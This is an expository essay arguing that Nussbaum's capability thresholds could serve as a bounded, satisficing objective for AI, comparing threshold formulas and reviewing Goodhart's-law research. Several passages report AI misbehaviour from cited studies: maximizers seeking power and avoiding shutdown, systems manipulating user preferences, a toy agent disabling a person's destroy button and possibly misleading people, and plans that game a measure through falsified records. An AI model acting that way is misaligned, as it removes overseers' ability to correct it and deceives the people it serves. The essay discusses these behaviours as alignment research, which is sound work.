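# Capability thresholds as a bounded target for AI

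## Capability lists and why they are proposed in place of preferences

A capability threshold is a minimum level of real opportunity, in some area of life such as health or political participation, that every person should have. The idea belongs to the capability approach, which philosophers and economists use to judge how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, began it in the 1970s. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it, with a list of ten capabilities.

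Nussbaum wrote with governments and constitutions in mind, but her list might also be useful to designers of AI systems, who have to choose what their systems pursue. They usually choose human preferences, so the system's goal is to find out what people want and get them as much of it as possible. A list of minimums would instead be a bounded target, meaning that a system could in principle meet every minimum in full, after which more of the same would count for nothing. Few authors have connected capability thresholds with the theory of how machines optimize, so the case for joining them rests largely on inference from work that had other purposes.

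### What a capability is

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if they choose to. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the stock example of fasting and starving. Both involve going without food, so the two people's functionings look alike, but the person fasting could eat and chooses not to, while the person starving has nothing to eat. Only a measure that includes what each person could do can distinguish them.

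The word "real" excludes opportunities that a person formally has but cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Another woman may live next door to the polling station and also lack the capability, because men will hurt her if she votes.

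Sen developed the idea of capabilities by criticizing two older ways of measuring how well off people are. Counting resources ignores differences in what people can do with them. For example, a wheelchair user with an average income has to spend part of it just to get around. Counting satisfaction can direct help to the wrong person. If the wheelchair user is cheerful by temperament and her able-bodied neighbour is very hard to please, a policy that tried to make the two equally satisfied would send the extra money to the neighbour. Sen also documented that people living in deprivation tend to cope by lowering their expectations, which matters a good deal when a powerful machine is doing the measuring.

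### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal of one

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that such a life requires ten central capabilities. In brief:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
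4. Senses, imagination and thought: using an educated mind, with freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: forming attachments, loving and grieving, without fear blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about it.
7. Affiliation: living with others, and standing among them as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
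9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and seeking work on equal terms.

Nussbaum holds that a society falls short of full justice, however rich it is, if it fails to guarantee all ten capabilities to every citizen at some appropriate threshold level. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she calls this a "minimum threshold conception of justice". She leaves the more exact specification to each society's citizens, legislatures and courts. Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear what the threshold is.

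The aim is to give people the capability, never to require the functioning. Nussbaum's example is the American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in political life but endorse citizens' right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their convictions. A government or machine that pushed everyone into voting, eating well and playing would therefore have misread the list.

Each capability counts separately. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) holds that the capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, and that reducing them to a single numerical scale distorts them. On this view, excellent schools do not make up for streets where women are afraid to walk. In the 2003 article, she writes that a society that neglects one item to promote the others has shortchanged its citizens. She allows that in practice it may have to set temporary priorities.

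Each person also counts separately. Nussbaum insists on treating everyone as an end and nobody as a means to the ends of others, so an average is not enough. If literacy in a country rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the remaining tenth have the same claim as before. She objects to economic growth as a measure of the quality of life for the same reason. Growth figures leave out how the deprived are doing, and women in particular often see little of a nation's general prosperity.

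Finally, the theory is partial, in that it does not describe the whole human good. Nussbaum offers the list as a set of entitlements without which no society can claim to be just, and as a "module" that people with quite different religions and philosophies can attach to their other beliefs. A world where everyone had reached all ten thresholds would satisfy the list even if it were dull or had large inequalities at the top, and the list would give no reason to prefer any alternative.

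Sen also writes about capabilities but declines to list them. He uses them mainly for comparison, as the United Nations' *Human Development Reports* do when they compare countries' health and schooling. As Nussbaum reads him, he does not name the central capabilities out of respect for democratic deliberation, and he says little about how to construct a threshold. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that he has a related reason, which is that a list should always be subject to revision and so is never complete.

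Nussbaum agrees with Sen that a list should be open to revision, and she calls her own open-ended. But she objects that freedom in general is too vague to be a goal, and perhaps not even a coherent one, because freedoms conflict. A business's freedom to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean surroundings, and somebody has to decide which matters more. In a public discussion at Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. Nussbaum replied that an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition, so it can't be a good freedom that he merely uses badly.

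Political philosophers can reasonably favour either comparing levels of capability or setting a list with thresholds, as Nussbaum does. Someone who has to write down an aim for a machine has more reason to side with Nussbaum, because her thresholds give the aim an end point. An aim based on comparison alone would always favour more capability, however much had been reached.

### Preferences as the usual target

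Preference maximization means choosing whatever one expects to satisfy people's preferences most. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this idea dominates research on making AI systems act according to human values, and they break it into four theses. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximize expected utility (the probability-weighted average of a numerical score over possible outcomes). The third is that a system serving one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should maximize the satisfaction of their preferences taken together.

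Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, fits this pattern. People state which of a system's outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and developers train the system to score highly.

For the case of many people, the standard technical argument comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that the AI system obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that every person does too, and that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another the system does as well. Then the system's score for an outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of individual scores:

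$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is how well person $i$'s preferences fare in that outcome, and the weights $w_i$ are fixed. The formula shows the contrast with Nussbaum. With equal weights, a gain of 10 for one person outweighs a loss of 9 for another, whoever they are and whatever the loss consists of. Each $U_i(x)$ combines everything person $i$ cares about into one number before the sum is taken.

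The strength of a person's preference is also a poor guide to what justice requires. Nussbaum compares a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets with the loss of the vote. Motorcyclists might pay quite a lot to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the vote and some would want to be paid to use it. An adviser who went by willingness to pay would therefore protect the freedom to ride without a helmet before the right to vote.

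Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against all four theses. People systematically depart from maximizing and often settle for an option that is good enough. They usually construct their preferences from reasons and values, and when two values are hard to compare, a person may have no settled preference, which a single score cannot represent. Expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. The paper also cites results that maximizers with a wide range of utility functions tend to seek power over their surroundings and avoid being shut down.

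Most of the complaints in that list are about what the score measures. The one about power and shutdown is about maximizing itself, and it would apply equally to a system that maximized human capabilities. Replacing preferences with capabilities therefore addresses, at best, only the complaints about measurement, and any help with the problem of maximizing has to come from the thresholds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a bad target for a system with broad scope, but they do not recommend a capability list instead. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated, and they accept preference-based scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A defender of Nussbaum's list can use their argument against preferences but has to make the case for the list separately.

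### Preferences that the system itself can change

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options, so satisfying it is weak evidence that her life is going well. Course notes from Pomona College reproduce an example that Nussbaum took from Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. It found that 45.6 per cent of widowers ranked their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition.

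The notes also record a student's caution that perhaps the widows had other priorities and were not mistaken about their needs. Moreover, the survey collected opinions about health, which are not quite preferences. The figures alone therefore do not prove much, but they do show how a planner who relied on complaints could have passed over the people in the worst condition.

In cases like this, poverty and custom shaped what people wanted, and no one had to intend the result. An AI system that serves preferences differs because it can influence the preferences it is scored on. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), a preprint about what should count as economic value once machines can do most cognitive work, warns that a system could become very effective at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow." A platform may learn which emotional states keep people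 engaged and tailor its persuasion to match. An AI delegate may faithfully follow a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her ability to change it. Ruan's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often such things happen.

A toy example shows why a strong system might change what people want instead of helping them get it. Suppose a woman wants five things and has two of them, so 40 per cent of her wants are satisfied. A system can raise that figure by helping her get the other three, which may be slow and expensive, or by talking her out of wanting them. If it talks her out of them, the figure rises to 100 per cent even though nothing in her life has improved.

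Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a closely related problem. Let a system's total score be $\sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $c_t$ is the context, such as the user's current instruction. The designer hopes that users will set the context and the system will adapt to it. But because the score is summed across contexts, the system can raise it by steering users towards instructions that are easy to satisfy.

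Defenders of preferences can try several repairs. One is to serve the preferences a person has now and ignore any she acquires later. That would block the trick in the toy example, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that optimizing for current preferences can itself shift or manipulate them. It also locks in any resignation she starts with, so a widow who expected little would go on getting little. Another repair is to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. This works well when her wants rest on mistakes of fact, but gives no answer when her values have changed, because neither the old set nor the new one is better informed. The remaining option is to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence on people's values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that nobody has an obvious way to do that.

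A capability standard avoids part of the difficulty. Whether a widow has access to adequate food does not depend on whether she complains, and persuading her to expect less does not bring her closer to the threshold. Manipulation would also tend to damage practical reason, the sixth item on the list, which covers a person's ability to form and criticize her own idea of a good life. Nussbaum was not writing about machines, so applying her list to them is an inference, though a short one. Nussbaum (2014) adds that the presence of capabilities in a society helps prevent pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming.

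A drawback of the capability approach, described in the Pomona College notes, is that people remain free to decide whether to use their capabilities, and someone with distorted preferences will decide by those preferences. A girl who has learned that school is not for her may never take a place that is open to her. She would still count as having the opportunity, unless the person applying the standard judged that her upbringing had removed it. The approach also faces a charge of paternalism, because the list names certain opportunities as good for people whether or not they want them. Much of the appeal of preference theories is that they avoid that sort of judgment. Nussbaum replies that nobody has to use the opportunities, and that the list is abstract enough for different societies to fill in differently. These replies weaken the charge, but the list still relies on some judgment about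 what people need, which is why anyone worried about adaptive preferences would want one.

### Proxies, and the appeal of enough

Systems cannot optimize "a good life" directly, so they optimize a proxy, a measure that stands in for what their designers care about. Preference satisfaction is one proxy for how well people's lives are going. Adaptive preferences are one case where this proxy fails, because they can be satisfied even when a person's life is going badly.

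How much this matters depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for options that score higher on its goal. Suppose a school wants its pupils to learn and measures learning by exam marks. Under light pressure to raise marks, teachers explain things better, and marks and learning rise together. Under more pressure, they drill old exam papers. Under extreme pressure, someone finds that the surest way to raise the average is to keep weak pupils home on exam day or alter the answer sheets. This illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Among ordinary options, high marks mostly go with learning, but the highest marks may come from strange options where marks no longer track learning, and a harder search is more likely to find them. Ruan makes the same point about powerful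 AI, where an optimizer can enormously magnify a small error in the objective.

Any practical measure of capabilities will also be an imperfect proxy, because what people have the opportunity to do is, if anything, harder to observe than what they choose.

The list still has two advantages as a target. First, its standard does not change when people's desires do, which removes one of the easiest ways for a system to score well without doing any good, namely changing what people want. People can revise the list, however, and a system able to influence desires could presumably influence the revisions too. Second, the list is satisfied once every person has reached every threshold, so a system pursuing it then has no reason to keep searching for improvements. Preference satisfaction can nearly always go a little higher, which gives a maximizer a reason to keep searching, including among strange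 options. Whether thresholds would restrain a powerful optimizer in practice is much less certain, and depends first on how someone turns the list into a goal.

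## Turning a list of minimums into a goal for a machine

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, a theory of justice based on capabilities needs a metric, which specifies the capabilities that matter, and a rule for how a society should distribute them. Nussbaum's list supplies the metric, and her thresholds supply the rule. Such a rule may be precise enough for a constitution, because courts and legislatures can settle hard cases as they arise. But a machine that searches for the best plan has to be able to compare any two plans, including two that both leave people below a threshold. Nussbaum's rule implies only that neither of those two plans is fully just.

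A designer has to replace the rule "get everyone above the thresholds" with a formula. At least five formulas are reasonable readings of that rule, and they can rank the same policies differently.

### Five formulas for one instruction

Let $x_{ij}$ be person $i$'s level of capability $j$, and let $\tau_j$ be the threshold for that capability. The shortfall is the distance by which a person is below the threshold, and it is zero for anyone at or above it:

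$$s_{ij} = \max(0,\ \tau_j - x_{ij})$$

A machine cannot set these levels directly, because the same resources give different people different opportunities, as in Sen's example of the wheelchair user. Ratti and Graves, following earlier writers, call the conditions that cause these differences conversion factors. All five formulas are therefore calculated from the levels people reach, not from the amount of resources the machine distributes.

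The simplest goal is to count how often a person has reached a threshold:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{1}[x_{ij} \ge \tau_j]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a million people and ten capabilities, the highest possible score is ten million.

Since Nussbaum requires all ten capabilities, a designer might prefer to count only the people who have reached every threshold:

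$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \prod_j \mathbf{1}[x_{ij} \ge \tau_j]$$

The product equals 1 for a person who has reached every threshold and 0 for everyone else, so partial progress doesn't count. For example, if every threshold is 10, raising someone from 0 to 9 on all of them adds nothing to the score.

Partial progress does count if the goal is to reduce the total shortfall:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}$$

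Combining the shortfalls into a single goal requires a common scale, on which one unit of missing health is as bad as one unit of missing political voice. Nussbaum objects to such scales. Dividing each shortfall by its threshold would express them all as percentages, but it's not obvious that being 10 per cent short of adequate health is as bad as being 10 per cent short of adequate play.

A designer who cares most about the largest gap can minimize that alone:

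$$\text{minimize } \max_{i,j}\ s_{ij}$$

This also needs a common scale, because the machine has to determine which gap is the largest.

Finally, the thresholds can act as constraints on some other goal $W$:

$$\text{maximize } W(x) \ \text{ subject to } x_{ij} \ge \tau_j \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j$$

$W$ might be income, preference satisfaction or the sum of everyone's capabilities. The thresholds exclude some plans, and $W$ ranks those that remain.

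A plan certain to bring everyone to every threshold would get the best possible score on both counts and both shortfall measures, and the constraints would permit it. The formulas therefore differ only in how they treat anything short of complete success, which is where any real machine would have to start.

### Three policies compared

Suppose there are two people, A and B, and two capabilities, each with a threshold of 10. The machine can choose one of three policies.

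| Policy | A's levels | B's levels | Plain sum | Thresholds reached | People above every threshold | Total shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 12 | 9, 9 | 42 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 10, 10 | 10, 8 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 40, 40 | 8, 8 | 96 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

R scores far higher than the others on the plain sum, which ignores the thresholds, because A has so much under it. Q has the most thresholds reached, since it is the only policy under which B reaches one. P has the smallest worst shortfall, and P and Q tie on total shortfall. If the machine counts people above both thresholds, all three policies tie, because A is above both under every policy and B under none.

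Small changes to a formula can break a tie or create one. P spreads B's shortfall over two capabilities, while Q concentrates it in one. A designer who thinks one big gap is worse than two small ones could square each shortfall before adding. P would then rank first, with a total of 2 against 4 for Q and 8 for R. If "worst shortfall" means the total shortfall of the worst-off person instead of the largest single gap, P and Q tie again at 2.

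The constraints exclude all three policies, because B is below a threshold in each, so a machine that followed the constraints strictly would have no permitted choice. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that AI systems should protect and increase people's power to reach their goals. They consider forbidding a system to let a measure of that power fall over time or drop below its starting level, but warn that such a rule might similarly lead to a problem with no solution.

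One option is to lower the floor until at least one policy passes. With a floor of 9, only P qualifies. With a floor of 8, all three qualify, and if $W$ is the plain sum, the machine chooses R. Lowering the floor by one unit moves the choice from the policy with the smallest worst shortfall to the one with the largest total shortfall.

Suppose there are two better policies, S and T. Under S, both people have exactly 10 in everything. Under T, B has 10 in everything and A has 40. S and T tie on both counts and both shortfall measures, since nobody is below a threshold in either. If the thresholds are constraints and $W$ is the plain sum, T scores 100 and S scores 40, and a policy that gave A 4,000 would beat T. Thresholds used as constraints therefore do not make a bounded target unless $W$ is bounded too.

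### Thresholds as constraints in a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a working system that uses thresholds as constraints, although they apply to a chatbot's answers rather than to people's lives. The method, SITAlign, steers a language model while it writes. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set minimums. It also penalizes the model for departing too far from its usual behaviour.

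The researchers chose the minimum for harmlessness by experiment. A small open model wrote 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts, and a second model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then assessed samples from different parts of that range. It judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers took −12 as a sufficient score. They also used a safety dataset to compare SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted mixture of the scores. SITAlign did 22.3 per cent better on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the baseline's, but the other method scored higher on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's minimum improved harmlessness slightly, and only up to a point, while helpfulness fell.

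These results support the modest point that more of a good thing can stop being worth what is given up for it. Someone setting minimums for people would need to change two features of the method. First, the score was a proxy with known errors, since GPT-4 rated up to a tenth of the passing answers as not harmless. Second, the constraints apply to expected scores. A rule requiring an expected level of 10 would allow a plan that gave someone an even chance of 4 or 16, which Nussbaum's guarantee would rule out.

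The paper calls its approach "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting what is good enough. But the system satisfices only on the secondary scores and maximizes the main one. The paper leaves for future research whether this kind of satisficing reduces the damage from optimizing a flawed score too hard.

### Capping the goal and stopping the search

People who say that a machine should aim at "enough" can be talking about either what the machine values or how it chooses.

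A capped goal is a goal whose score stops rising at the threshold, pursued by an agent that still maximizes the expected score. Minimizing total shortfall is an example, because it is equivalent to maximizing a sum in which each level counts only up to its threshold:

$$U(x) = \sum_i \sum_j \min(x_{ij}, \tau_j)$$

In the example with A and B, the highest possible score is 40. P and Q each score 38, and R scores 36. Each of these scores equals 40 minus the total shortfall. A's extra 30 units in each capability under R add nothing to the score.

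A stopping rule is a way of choosing that accepts an option once it is good enough instead of looking for the best. The agent fixes a level $u_0$ and accepts any plan $a$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U(x) \mid a] \ge u_0$$

where the left side is the expected score if the agent carries out the plan. An agent that accepts options in this way is a satisficer.

The difference appears when outcomes are uncertain, as they always are. Suppose three plans have expected scores of 39.5, 39.9 and 39.99 out of 40, and the plan with 39.99 uses drastic methods to remove the last small risks. An agent maximizing the capped goal has to choose the drastic plan because it has the highest expected score. A satisficer with a level of 39 may accept any of them, perhaps the first it finds. With the cap, the maximizing agent has no reason to give A more than 10 of anything, but it still has a reason to make sure that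 nobody slips to 9.

A designer can use either device without the other. A satisficer could pursue an uncapped goal, for instance by accepting any plan that it expects to bring national income to a set figure. Conversely, an ordinary optimizer given most of the formulas above would maximize a capped goal. Nussbaum's theory supports capping the goal, or something close to it, because it is about what people are owed. It does not address how a machine should search, so any case for a stopping rule has to come from somewhere else.

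### The Doughnut as a target for AI

The clearest proposal to give AI threshold targets comes from economists who reject growth as a goal for rich countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty of making AI serve human values is partly economic. They expect that if companies develop powerful AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, the AI will learn to pursue growth too, possibly at people's expense. One of their remedies is to replace optimizing with satisficing.

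Their model is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation, with minimums for things like health, education and access to energy. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling, with upper limits on pressures such as climate change and water use. Humanity should live between the rings. The social minimums overlap with Nussbaum's list, but some of them, including equality and social cohesion, describe societies rather than each person's opportunities. So reaching the social foundation would not guarantee that every individual had reached every threshold.

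O'Neill and colleagues define satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on another, and without pushing any one objective to an extreme. They explicitly exclude merely finding a feasible solution, or ceasing to optimize once the minimums are met. Their definition leaves open whether the machine should maximize a capped goal or follow a stopping rule. It excludes the simplest stopping rule, and the ban on extremes seems to exclude unrestrained maximizing, but they don't provide a decision procedure between the two.

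O'Neill and colleagues do not choose among the formulas either, but one of their examples shows why a choice is needed. In it, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity while worsening employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases some ecological pressures and increases others. Whether the social changes add up to progress depends on the formula. If no threshold is crossed in either direction, the number of thresholds reached stays the same. Total shortfall might rise or fall, and the worst shortfall depends only on the largest gap. If "non-substitutable" means that no gain can make up for a loss, this future and the present cannot be ranked. The question is pressing because the world is already well outside the Doughnut. O'Neill and colleagues cite estimates that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their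 essential needs.

On safety, they argue that it is harder to imagine a disaster from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one tasked with maximizing gross domestic product. That is plausible, but it compares the Doughnut with an unusually bad goal, and what people find hard to imagine is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. They also want limits on energy and computing, public or cooperative ownership of AI companies, and a preference for AI tools over systems that act independently. Adopting all of these measures might make the world safer whatever goal its machines had.

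*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, also rejects aggregated human preferences as the target. It proposes competence as the objective, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These constraints set a floor for an AI system's behavior rather than for people's lives, so a system could respect all of them in a society where many people remained below Nussbaum's thresholds.

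### A small test with machine learning

Two of the economists, Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), had already tried machine learning on a model of the Doughnut in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*. They built a toy economy with one environmental indicator and one social indicator, each with a critical minimum. The environment is a stock that renews itself unless it falls below a tipping point. Consuming from the stock raises the social indicator by an amount that depends on how efficiently the economy uses resources. A policy consists of two numbers, one for consumption and one for efficiency.

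The researchers first asked whether a program could learn to predict which policies end up inside the Doughnut. They simulated 500 random policies and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to classify them. The best region had high efficiency, above about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderate consumption, between about 0.20 and 0.38. Consumption below that range left needs unmet, and consumption above it also took the economy outside the Doughnut. The program classified 96.8 per cent of cases correctly. In a larger sample, 91.2 per cent of policies were outside the Doughnut, so labelling every policy "outside" would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, the program reduced errors from roughly 9 per cent to 3 per cent.

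They then trained a second program to move from a bad policy to a good one in small steps. It used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. The policies formed a 10-by-10 grid, with some squares made especially bad to serve as obstacles. After 30,000 practice runs, the program reached the Doughnut and avoided the obstacles.

The reward matters more here than the success on such a small grid. Let $v_n$ be the average distance of indicator $n$ above its minimum, negative if it is below, and let $w_n$ be its weight. Their score then amounts to

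$$D = \begin{cases} \sum_n w_n \min(v_n, 0) & \text{if any indicator fails to exceed its minimum} \\ \sum_n w_n v_n & \text{if every indicator exceeds its minimum} \end{cases}$$

Outside the Doughnut, $D$ is the negative of the weighted total shortfall, and a surplus on one indicator cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Inside, $D$ is a plain weighted sum that keeps rising, so the program was maximizing a goal without a cap. With A and B from the earlier example and equal weights, a world where both had 11 in everything would score 1. If A's levels rose to 40 and B's stayed at 11, the score would be 15.5.

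Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that a single score does not fully fit the Doughnut, where good performance on one indicator should not compensate for bad performance on another, and say they are still looking for alternatives. They present the study as a proof of concept, with a much larger economic model as the next step. The study shows that standard methods can find a region defined by thresholds when two numbers describe every policy. It does not test whether a threshold target restrains a capable system, because the program could only move around the grid.

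### The case for maximizing capabilities

Capabilities can also serve as an unbounded target. *The capability approach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for giving people as many valuable combinations of options as possible. Someone who can be a parent or have a job, but not both, has fewer combinations than someone who can do both. The author rejects Nussbaum's master list and would judge the options by how much people value them.

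Part of the argument is that options have value even when nobody takes them. The post describes two girls who both want to become doctors and both succeed. One girl's parents would have allowed nothing else, while the other could have chosen any career. Their preferences are equally satisfied, but the author considers the second girl much better off.

The post argues that options are safer to maximize than happiness. A godlike AI that maximized happiness might put everyone on a drug drip, whereas one that maximized valuable options would let people decide what to do with them. People want very different things, and they usually know what they want better than any optimizer does. The author does not claim that this solves AI alignment.

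This is a good argument against choosing one functioning, such as feeling happy, and forcing it on everyone. It does less to show that maximizing options would be safe, because a machine still needs a measure of options, which a hard search could exploit. If people can combine options freely, $n$ options give $2^n$ combinations, so adding one trivial option to ten others doubles the count from 1,024 to 2,048. Weighting combinations by their value would help, but the author concedes in the post that people value them very differently. In a later correction, the author agrees with a critic that the capability approach doesn't specify whether to maximize capabilities.

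Heitzig and Potham develop a more careful version, inspired by Sen. They measure a person's power by her chances of attaining a wide range of possible goals, whether or not she currently has them. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals she chooses has three bits of power, since $2^3 = 8$. The measure allows for human limits, so a machine would not gain by giving people more choices than they could handle.

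To combine people's power, they use the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits and $\xi$ controls how strongly the formula favours those with little. Take $\xi = 1$ and two people with three bits each, which gives $P = 2$. If one person drops to two bits, no gain to the other can bring $P$ back to 2, even if she can now choose among a million goals. The formula thus protects people with few options without any threshold. A gain to somebody who already has a great deal counts for very little, but it never counts for nothing, so the target has no end point.

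Heitzig and Potham's system maximizes "softly", taking better actions more often without always taking the best. If one action is better than another by one bit, the system is $2^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose it, where $\beta$ is the degree of maximization. That makes it twice as likely when $\beta$ is 1, and 1,024 times as likely when $\beta$ is 10. Heitzig and Potham want to limit $\beta$ because their measure almost certainly misses subtle aspects of power, which full maximization might push into a bad state. Even with this limit, no action ever counts as good enough for the system to stop comparing. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), concludes that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility.

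One of their own results should worry anyone who wants to maximize capabilities. In a toy model, a machine helps one person reach her goals, and she has one button to pause it and another to destroy it. The machine usually leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because its destruction would permanently reduce her power. They also suggest, without a formal analysis, that such a machine might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make cooperation harder. Thresholds would remove the motive for self-protection if the person would stay above every threshold without the machine, since its destruction would then cause no shortfall. If she depended on it to stay above one, a machine minimizing her shortfall would still have a reason to disable the button.

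## Why aiming at enough may be safer than aiming at the most

Measures of capability, such as clinic records, school enrolment figures and surveys about who could get to a polling station, will sometimes be wrong. The best argument for a bounded target is that it does less harm than an unbounded one when that happens. This argument rests on the claims that a flawed measure tends to mislead most at very high scores, and that a machine with a limited target can leave more of the world alone. Mathematical models support both claims under certain conditions, and experiments with language models support the first.

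### How errors take over at high scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple model of a flawed measure. Let $G$ be the true value of a plan and $M$ its measured value. The two differ by an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

One way to model optimization is to discard every plan whose measured value is below a bar $m$, then raise $m$ to represent a harder search. If the measure is still useful, the average true value of the remaining plans should rise as $m$ increases.

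Whether aiming at enough is safer depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), huge errors almost never happen. Under a power law they are much more common, because each doubling in size only divides an error's frequency by the same fixed number.

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the average true value keeps rising with the bar, so searching harder keeps helping. Suppose instead that true values range only from 0 to 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's, the average rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless. If the errors follow a power law, the average rises and then falls sharply. They call this strong Goodhart, because further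 optimization does harm.

A calculation with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula shows how a high score can become a bad sign. If a plan must score at least 4 to pass, a plan with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 3, and a worthless plan needs an error of at least 4. Under a power law, the errors above a given level exceed it by an average amount proportional to that level. With the exponent they use in their graphs, the average excess is two thirds of the level. The good plans that pass therefore score 6 on average and the worthless ones about 6.7, so anyone choosing among them by score would tend to pick the worthless ones.

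In this version of the model, as the bar goes up, the average true value falls back to what a random choice among all the plans would give, but no lower. This limit depends on the errors being unrelated to the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. The average true value then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. Errors in measuring capabilities could easily behave like this. Falsifying health records, for example, both makes a plan bad and makes the error in measuring it large.

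Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors and true values are unrelated. For normal distributions, this changes little. If true values vary more than errors, the average true value still grows without limit as the bar rises. They call this result benign because, although the measure gradually stops distinguishing among the top plans, those plans are all very good.

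Their other case is less comforting. True values cannot fall below zero, errors have a heavy tail, and the largest errors go with the lowest true values. When the bar $m$ is high, the average true value of the passing plans is roughly

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 10$, this gives about 1/100 if $b = 3$ and about 1/1,000 if $b = 4$. So the lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, the reverse of what the earlier paper would suggest. A designer therefore has to ask which plans the big errors belong to, as well as how common they are.

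Neither paper measures the errors of a real system, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far its suggestions will shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, while the best version had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the true goal overall even when the version that scores highest on it is very bad.

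### Ten thousand plans

A maximizer in effect accepts only the top-scoring plan it can find, so the score a plan needs rises as the maximizer gets better at searching. If a machine only has to reach a fixed threshold $m$, that score can stay the same however good the machine becomes at searching. This helps only if $m$ is below the point where measured value and true value diverge.

Suppose a machine can choose among 10,000 plans for improving access to health care. One plan games the measure, perhaps by getting clinics to record visits that never happened, and scores highest. Another 1,000 plans pass the threshold without gaming the measure. A maximizer always picks the plan that games the measure. A machine that chooses at random among the passing plans has a 1 in 1,001 chance of picking it. If someone raises the threshold until only 10 of the other plans pass, that chance rises to 1 in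 11.

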